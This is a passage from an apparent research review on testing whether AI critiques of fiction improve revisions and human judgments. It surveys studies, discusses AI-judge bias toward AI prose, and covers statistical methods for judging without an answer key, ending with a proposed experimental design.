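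Kim and colleagues then trained the writing model on pairs of drafts and better revisions, so that its first drafts would be more like its revisions. Its WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with the critic trained on the joint score. It reached 75.63 with a critic rewarded only for the final text, 75.18 with one rewarded only for the critique, and 75.41 with the large untrained critic. Alternating between training the critic and training the writing model raised the score to 76.72.

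The joint score beat the simpler reward by only a third of a point. Kim and colleagues generated three sets of texts from each trained model, but this doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the training. The lead was larger when the critics' comments went straight to the reviser (75.11 against 74.44).

AI models did most of the judging. gpt-oss-120B gave the joint scores, and Claude Opus 4.8, from another company, agreed with it on the best of four critiques for 89.5% of tasks, counting shared ties. Three university students also compared texts from the trained writers on 50 tasks without knowing which model wrote which. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the joint score to the untrained one on 42 tasks, and to the one trained with the large critic on 35. These results are encouraging, but people did not compare the revisions from the control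 experiment, so the 1.81 points come only from an automatic evaluator.

### Revisions of fiction

The closest study of fiction to this control experiment is *CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The system estimates 304 features of an AI-written story, such as how it releases information and how neatly it ends. It then chooses up to five changes that should make the story more like human fiction and turns them into written advice, which an AI editor uses to rewrite the whole story. In the control conditions, the editor received either a bare request to rewrite the story or the same number of random instructions.

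For each of 20 writing prompts, eight reviewers read five unlabeled stories in random order and chose the two that most resembled natural human writing. A reviewer choosing at random would pick each version 40% of the time.

| Version | How often reviewers chose it |
|---|---|
| Story by a human author | 73.8% |
| AI story rewritten with targeted advice | 45.6% |
| AI story rewritten after a bare request | 30.6% |
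| AI story rewritten with random advice | about 26% |
| Original AI story | 24.4% |

The targeted advice gained 21 points over the original, but a bare request would have gained 6 of those. As on WritingBench, advice that didn't fit the story did no better than a bare request. But the reviewers judged which stories seemed human, not which were good. Many lay readers like AI prose at least as much as human prose, so a rewrite that seems more human won't necessarily please them more.

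Professional writers judged quality more directly in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). Eighteen of them edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three AI models from 2024, making 8,035 changes. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the changes, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The researchers also had AI models edit the paragraphs in two steps, first marking the weak passages, which is a very simple form of critique, and then rewriting each one.

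Twelve of the same writers then ranked three versions of each paragraph from 1 (best) to 3. The writers' edits averaged about 1.5, the AI edits 2.0 and the unedited paragraphs 2.5. In half of the tests, a professional writer had marked the weak passages for the AI to rewrite, and in the other half, the AI had found them itself. The AI-edited paragraphs had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases, so the professional's marking had no visible benefit. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the reviser matters more than the critic. However, participants in the main test did not compare the two kinds of AI edit directly, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. A pilot had included both kinds, but participants found it hard to rank four versions.

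These judges had also learned to edit from the same list of seven faults that the AI editor used, so they may have rewarded the removal of those faults more than other readers would. Readers can spot a cliché in a single paragraph, but not a story's slow middle or unearned ending.

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques of complete stories of about 300 words. Three copies of a small AI model each wrote a science-fiction story, criticized the others' drafts and revised their own, over three rounds. The copies did not see each other's revisions, a restriction meant to keep the stories from becoming alike. GPT-4o rated the stories out of 5 on five qualities, including character and world-building. The revised stories averaged 4.0, compared with 3.5 for stories the same model wrote in one attempt. The one-attempt scores varied far more, so much of the gain may come from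 avoiding very bad stories.

Nine students rated stories from the peer-review system but none written in a single attempt, so their ratings can't confirm that the critiques improved anything. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.61 to 0.69, which makes the AI judge a fair guide to their opinions of the stories they read. The peer-review system also used about nine times as much computing as a single attempt. In another condition, copies of the model read one another's drafts and updated their own over three rounds, but none was assigned to be a critic. GPT-4o gave those stories an average of 3.84, so they achieved about two-thirds of the peer-review system's gain over a single attempt. These copies also saw one another's revisions, so comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques.

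*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) collected creativity ratings for 427 story versions. Each story went through six steps: plan, draft, review, revision, second review and second revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each step. People did every step for some stories, AI did every step for others, and for the rest people had one role and AI had the others. A separate group of 227 lay readers rated the versions from 1 to 7, with four readers for each. They didn't know whether they were reading a draft or a revision, or who had written it.

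Two rounds of review and revision changed the creativity ratings very little, though with about 24 chains in each condition, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Ratings clearly rose only when AI reviewed and revised drafts by people. But the all-AI stories averaged 5.10 and the all-human ones 4.35, so an AI reviser might have raised the ratings without any review, and the study had no chains without reviews to test this.

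The researchers also report that revisers usually took little of the advice. When a revision helped a great deal, the reviser had sometimes done much more than repair the draft. For example, one draft about a young man asleep on a bench had little to do with its prompt about an AI. The reviser turned the scene into an AI's first moments of consciousness, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

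In an older case, the critique was passable but the reviser was poor. *Can ChatGPT edit fiction?* (Day, Otmar and colleagues, 2024), an article in The Conversation, describes how four Australian editors asked the free version of ChatGPT to edit three successive drafts of "The Ninch", a published story by one of them, Rose Michael. Its advice included more dialogue, shorter sentences and an ending that resolved the mystery. The editors found the advice mostly sound but so general that it would suit almost any story, and it hardly changed from one draft to the next. A control group given critiques of other stories would expose such advice, because it would work equally well in that group.

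When the editors asked ChatGPT to rework the first draft, it cut the story drastically and filled it with stock phrases. The original hints that a girl who loves the sea may be a selkie, a seal in human form, but in ChatGPT's version she comes home with "a shiny fish". By contrast, a human editor had told Michael that the narrator's emotions at the end didn't seem to fit the situation, and Michael worked on the story until a magazine accepted it.

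The four editors judged the result themselves, knowing which version was which, and one of them had written the story. Michael revised with human advice and ChatGPT revised with its own, so any difference between the versions could come from the advice or from the reviser. To compare the critics, the editors would have had to give both sets of advice to similar writers. The case dates from February 2024, so it doesn't show how well current AI models edit.

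### AI judges and AI prose

Many of these results depend on AI judges, which tend to favour AI prose even when the writer isn't identified. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (August 2026) collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and an AI judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told their source.

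The people saw little difference between the AI and human stories. They rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11, and gave every one of them a perfect 5 for creativity and five other qualities. Its ratings of the human stories correlated only weakly with people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.01 for surprise.

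Tutone and colleagues tested only one AI judge, an open model, and others may be less biased. But choosing a judge from a different company than the reviser may not remove the bias. In data from an earlier study, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the models seemed to share a general preference for AI text, with no detectable extra preference for their own writing.

When an AI revises a person's draft, the revision contains more AI prose than the draft, so a judge biased toward AI prose will prefer it whatever the critique was like. Comparing it with a revision the AI made when asked to revise without a critique removes much of this bias, because both revisions contain AI prose. Some bias will remain if the critique makes the AI rewrite more of the draft. If an AI also wrote the draft, the judge may already give it 5 out of 5 and be unable to record an improvement.

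Checking an AI judge against people once isn't enough. The judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had agreed strongly with people in an earlier study, but on pairs of stories by newer models it agreed with them only 64.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Testers need people to judge at least a sample of the revisions they are testing.

Even human readers can mistake length for improvement. In the October study, longer stories tended to get higher creativity ratings, so the researchers adjusted the ratings for word count. A reviser who follows advice to add detail will usually make a story longer, and without such an adjustment, the critique may seem to have improved the story when it only made it longer.

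### Revision can make stories alike

Readers who compare a draft with its revision see one story at a time, so they can't tell whether a reviser is changing every story in the same way. An editor who read thirty revisions would notice if they all ended with the same image.

In a study by Li, Hu and colleagues, AI revision may have improved individual stories while making them more alike. They had a program compare the meanings of stories written for the same prompt, and defined diversity as one minus the average similarity. After AI reviewed and revised stories that people had drafted, their diversity score fell from about 0.35 to 0.28, while their creativity ratings rose.

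Human revision can also reduce diversity. In the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11, although these stories remained far more varied than the AI ones. Some of that loss may be harmless, since bringing a stray draft back to its prompt also makes it more like the other stories. When people revised AI drafts, however, diversity rose by 0.23.

The critic can also cause the uniformity. If it tells every writer to resolve the mystery, as ChatGPT told Michael, writers who follow the advice will write more tidy endings. A tester can check for this by measuring diversity in the control groups too. If stories become more alike after real critiques than after a simple request to revise, the critiques are probably responsible.

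### Helping a writer and helping a judge

How much a critique improves a story may not match how much it helps someone judge it. For example, a novel might keep two sisters apart for thirty years over a misunderstanding that one phone call would clear up, without explaining why neither of them calls. A critique that points this out may settle an editor's decision to reject the manuscript. But a reviser may be unable to fix the premise without writing a different novel, so revisions may beat the draft only about half the time, and the critique would have almost no measured utility.

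By contrast, if a critic points out that chapter three has "there" instead of "their", any reviser can fix this, and nearly every reader who notices the difference will prefer the corrected version. The critic's note has a utility close to 100%, but it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the novel.

Praise can also help a judge without helping a reviser. The comment "The last chapter justifies the slow opening" could stop a hurried judge from rejecting a good book, but it gives the reviser nothing to do, except perhaps leave the opening alone. A critic that learns only from successful revisions has little reason to write such comments, although a judge needs to know a story's strengths as well as its faults.

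The joint score has a similar limit, because it rewards critiques that the reviser can carry out. That makes sense for training a writing assistant. But in the martial-arts example, an editor could have learned more about the story's problems from the larger critic's call for a complete redesign than from the smaller critic's short list of additions. A critic trained to suit a weak reviser may learn to avoid the deepest faults because that reviser can't fix them. This could make it less useful to someone choosing between manuscripts, even if it helps writers more with revision.

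Revision tests give some evidence of whether critiques are true. If revisions made after a critique of the story itself consistently beat those made after a critique of another story, the critic has probably noticed something real about the text. This is stronger evidence than a rater's opinion that the critique sounds sensible. But it doesn't show how much the fault should count against the story, which a judge needs to know. None of these studies gave the critiques to people who then had to choose between two different stories.

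## Combining several imperfect measures in one study

An imperfect proxy is more useful when paired with one that goes wrong for different reasons. For example, a panel of writers may overrate ornate prose, while general readers may overrate an easy style. If critiques bring judges closer to the panel's judgments but not the readers', the critic may just share the panel's taste. If they bring judges closer to both groups, it's more likely that the critiques point to something in the stories, because the critic would otherwise have to share both biases.

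Two proxies together can also make a more accurate standard. Suppose the panel and the readers each pick the better story in 70% of pairs, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If the tester counts only the pairs where they agree, a ten-point gain in judges' real accuracy shows up as about seven points, instead of the four measured against either proxy alone. Detecting it takes about 760 usable verdicts per group, or about 1,300 including verdicts on the discarded pairs, compared with 2,400 using one proxy.

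Combining measures works only if their errors are independent. If the readers have heard what the panel thought and repeat it, the two groups agree on every pair but are still right on only 70% of them. Adding a third proxy with the same fault would make the tester more confident without making the standard more accurate. The pairs on which both groups agree are also likely to be easier to judge, so judges need a critique less.

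### Campbell and Fiske's test

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe a way to check whether two measures agree because they capture the same quality or because they share a method. They treat every score as a product of both the quality and the method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods. Measures of the same quality by different methods should then correlate more strongly than measures of different qualities by the same method.

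Suppose experts and ordinary readers both rate a set of stories on how polished the prose is and how interesting the narrative is. The table shows two sets of invented results.

| Ratings compared | Correlation if the measures work | Correlation if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Polish by experts and polish by readers | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interest by experts and interest by readers | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Polish and interest, both by experts | 0.35 | 0.80 |
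| Polish and interest, both by readers | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Polish by experts and interest by readers | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Interest by experts and polish by readers | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In the first set, experts and readers largely agree about which stories are polished, and both groups distinguish polish from interest. In the second set, an expert who finds a story interesting nearly always calls it polished too. The two groups' ratings of polish correlate at 0.40 (top row), but experts' ratings of polish correlate almost as well with readers' ratings of interest (0.30), so most of the agreement is probably about whether the story is likeable. A tester who saw only the 0.40 might conclude that the groups agree about polish.

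The drop from 0.80 to 0.30 suggests that most of the link between polish and interest comes from the raters. If the two qualities really went together, the correlation within each group would also be high, but experts' ratings of polish would predict readers' ratings of interest nearly as well as they predict the experts' own. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression influences every specific rating. Campbell and Fiske cite a case from 1920, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices.

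Real measures often fail the test. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Ratings of different qualities correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same quality at only 0.10 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences. They also set an easier requirement, that measures of the same quality by different methods should correlate more than measures that share neither quality nor method. The second set of invented results narrowly meets this requirement.

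The test still works under some kinds of shared bias. If experts and readers both know that a famous author wrote some of the stories, all four correlations between the groups will rise together, and the tester can still see whether the correlations for the same quality are higher than the others. But the test can't detect a shared bias tied to one quality. If both groups mistake long words for polish, their ratings of polish will agree closely and the measure will seem excellent.

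A tester can apply the same reasoning to critiques. A critique that discusses only the prose should improve judges' ratings of polish more than their ratings of interest. If both improve equally, the judges may have adopted the critic's general opinion of the story instead of using the comments on the prose.

### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Campbell and Fiske's test assesses whole measures. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) presents a statistical model, developed for medical records, that estimates each judge's accuracy without an answer key. One of its examples uses five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

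The computer starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each judge's error rates against those answers, then revises the answers by giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the answers and error rates stop changing.

With pairs of stories, three judges are enough to show why this can work. Suppose each judge is right with probability *a* whichever story is better, and let *c* = 2*a* − 1, so that *c* is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. If two judges err independently, the rate at which they agree is

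agreement = (1 + *c*₁*c*₂) / 2.

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product *c*₁*c*₂. Three judges give three such products, from which the tester can work out each *c*:

*c*₁² = (*c*₁*c*₂ × *c*₁*c*₃) / *c*₂*c*₃.

Say judges A and B agree on 62% of pairs, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%. The products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. For judge A, *c*² is 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so *c* is 0.6 and A is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C, and none of it requires knowing which stories are better.

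The method assumes that each pair has a better story, that the judges do better than chance, and that their errors are independent given the right answer. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe a case where the last assumption is doubtful. Three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that the second reader missed 36% of the cases of thickened lung lining, compared with about 24% for the others, and raised more false alarms. But the second reader may only have used different criteria. The same figures could also arise if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes.

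If two thriller readers and one reader of literary fiction judge the same stories, the model will treat the thriller readers' shared taste as the truth and rate the literary reader as inaccurate.

The method fails when every judge has read the same critique. If three judges all read the coin-toss critique, the formula gives each an accuracy of 90%, though they are right only half the time. If one of them is replaced by a careful reader who saw no critique and is right in 75% of pairs, this reader agrees with each of the other two only 50% of the time. The model then puts the only good judge's accuracy at the level of guessing.

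With four or more judges, a tester can check how well the model fits the data, which may reveal two judges who copy each other. But if every judge copies the same critique, the model fits perfectly and its accuracy estimates measure agreement with the critic. The tester should therefore estimate accuracy only from judges who have seen no critique.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

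The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, asks judges for an extra piece of information. Each judge chooses a story and also predicts what share of the other judges will choose it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the judges predicted:

score = log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Judges also earn points for accurate predictions.

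Suppose a story contains a well-hidden clue that its narrator is dead. The 40% of judges who spot it prefer this story to a tidier rival, but they know the clue is easy to miss and predict that only 35% of judges will choose the story. The other 60% don't know there is a clue, so they prefer the rival and predict that 15% will choose the story. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 21%, so the story scores log(0.40 / 0.21) = 0.64, while the more popular rival scores −0.24. The story wins because more judges chose it than the group predicted.

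The method was designed to reward honesty. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than those who don't. An honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be more common than the group predicted on average. This reasoning requires a large group whose members start with similar beliefs about what people like and differ only in their own reactions, which may not be true of a group that includes both thriller fans and poets.

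*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method with lists of brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method discourages bluffing, such as praising a difficult story to seem clever.

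It is less certain that the method can identify the better story. Prelec and two colleagues extended the idea in 2017. Their version, described in the blog post *Surprising Popularity*, treats an answer as more likely to be true if it is surprisingly popular, meaning more common than people predicted. People can use the method on almost any question because the organizers never need to learn the truth, and MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists artistic judgments among its current uses. But a story can be surprisingly popular either because some judges noticed a clue in the text that others missed or because of taste. If 40% of judges love melodrama and everyone assumes that few do, the melodramatic story will be surprisingly popular even though no judge missed a clue.

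A shared critique can distort this method too. Suppose 90% of judges follow the critique. Because they don't know that the others have also read it, they predict that only 60% will agree with them. The critic's choice then looks surprisingly popular. The tester should either tell judges what the others have read or use this method only with judges who have seen no critique.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

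These methods usually make a judge pick one answer, even when the judge thinks another is just as good. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give the example of deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur. Each answer is correct under a reasonable reading. In fiction, a judge can take "Does the ending work?" to mean "Does it surprise the reader?" or "Does it follow from what came before?"

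Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They examined how this would affect the choice of an AI judge, using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks on qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Researchers usually choose the AI judge whose single answers best match people's single answers. Judges chosen that way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the full sets of reasonable answers.

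The usual method goes wrong because people and models choose differently when more than one answer seems reasonable. Two raters may agree that a summary could reasonably be called either "fluent" or "not fluent", but one picks "fluent" and the other picks "not fluent". When the AI judges had called a summary not fluent, the chance that they would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

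The 31% is the worst case and rests partly on simulation. The existing datasets contained only one answer per person for each item, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about which other answers those people would have accepted. None of the tasks involved judging stories. As a remedy, asking people for about 100 items both to pick a single answer and to mark every answer they would accept worked nearly as well as doing so for every item.

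For pairs of stories, the simplest version is to let the panel say that either choice would be reasonable. Suppose that is true of 30 pairs in 100, and critiques raise judges' accuracy on the other 70 from 65% to 75%. If the panel has to pick a winner in all 100, its picks in the 30 close pairs are effectively random, and the measured gain shrinks from ten points to seven even if the panel is right about the other 70. Leaving out the close pairs restores the ten-point gain, but the result then applies only to pairs with a clear difference.

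### A complete study

A tester could combine these methods in one experiment using short stories of about 1,500 words, which each take six minutes to read. The stories should be unpublished and written by people, so that reputation and prejudice against AI prose don't affect the result.

1. The tester pairs the stories within genres, making about 530 pairs. Three experts read every pair alone, without critiques. Each expert picks the better story, says whether the other choice would also be reasonable, and rates both stories for polish and interest.
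2. The tester drops the pairs in which most of the experts would accept either choice. If that removes a quarter of them, about 400 remain.
3. The tester randomly assigns 400 judges to receive no critique, 400 to receive real critiques and 120 to receive misleading ones. Each judge reads ten pairs and gives a first verdict on each.
4. Judges in the critique groups then read a page about the two stories, while the others spend the same time looking back over them. Everyone gives a second verdict.
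5. Once all the verdicts are in, 25 new readers read each pair without seeing any critiques or other opinions. They pick the better story and rate both for polish and interest.

For each misleading critique, a coin toss decides which story the critic must favour, and the critic must include a false criticism that a judge could check against the text. The tester should warn all the judges that critiques may be wrong. The tester should also have the critic write a new critique for each judge, so that one badly chosen phrase can't sway everyone who reads the same pair of stories.

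The group without critiques shows how many judges would change their minds after a second look alone. Testing whether critiques save reading time would take another 400 judges, who would read the critique first and then as much of the stories as they like.

### How many judges the study needs

As before, if three independent experts are each right in 65% of pairs, their majority verdict is right in 72%. If each later reader prefers the better story in only 55% of pairs, the majority of 25 readers prefers it in about 69%. Both standards are right about 70% of the time, so if judges' accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, their agreement with either standard would rise only from 56% to 60%. With the usual settings, the study needs about 2,400 independent verdicts per group to detect that rise, compared with about 330 if it had an answer key.

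Ten verdicts from one judge aren't fully independent, because some judges are better than others. If a judge's verdicts correlate at 0.05, ten of them carry about as much information as seven independent ones, so 400 judges provide the equivalent of about 2,750 independent verdicts. The surplus is useful because if the panel was wrong about a pair, all ten judges who read it lose a point.

The group with misleading critiques can be smaller because the tester knows which story the coin flip selected. Judges who ignore the critique will pick that story half the time, whatever its quality. With 120 judges, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%.

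The judges would spend about 1,840 hours reading stories, the experts about 320 and the later readers 2,000, which is a lot of work for a test of very short fiction.

### What would count for and against the critiques

The table shows four possible results. Each arrow shows the change from judges without critiques to judges with real ones. The last column shows how often judges given a misleading critique picked the story it favoured.

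| Explanation | Match with the panel | Match with later readers | Sided with the misleading critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques help, and judges check them | 56% → 60% | 56% → 60% | About 50% |
| Critiques help, but judges also trust bad ones | 56% → 60% | 56% → 60% | About 75% |
| The critic shares the panel's bias | 56% → 66% | 56% → 54% | About 75% |
| Critiques make no difference | 56% → 56% | 56% → 56% | About 50% |

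The first result would be the best evidence for the critiques, because they would have moved judges towards the verdicts of two groups that never saw them, and the judges would have resisted critiques unrelated to quality. The second would also show that real critiques improve verdicts, but the benefit would depend on the critic being right, so a worse critic could do harm.

The third result has the largest gain against the panel and would look like a success in a study with only a panel. The fall among later readers suggests that the critic has passed on the panel's taste. But experts and readers could also want different things from a story, and the critiques could have helped with what experts want. The ratings of polish and interest can help separate these explanations. If experts and readers agree about both qualities but experts care more about polish, the critiques may have taught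 judges to notice something real. A second panel with a different background would also help.

The number of verdicts that changed in each direction is also informative. A four-point gain in agreement with the panel could mean that 4% of verdicts moved to the panel's choice and none moved away, or that 12% moved to it and 8% moved away. In the second case, critiques made 8% of verdicts worse by the panel's standard, even though they helped on average. An editor might want to know which kinds of comment had this effect before relying on critiques.

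The size of the real improvement would remain uncertain even if the study succeeded. The tester could use Dawid and Skene's method to estimate the experts' accuracy from how often they agree. But with 400 pairs and the expected rate of agreement, the panel's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 78%. A four-point gain in matches would then correspond to a real gain of 7 to 15 points, assuming the experts' errors are independent.

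Equal match rates would also leave doubt about whether critiques help, because the margin of error would be nearly three points either way, which corresponds to about seven points of real accuracy. Counting only the pairs on which the panel and the later readers agreed would narrow the seven points to about five. The study could therefore rule out a ten-point gain in accuracy on stories like these, but it could easily miss a three-point gain.
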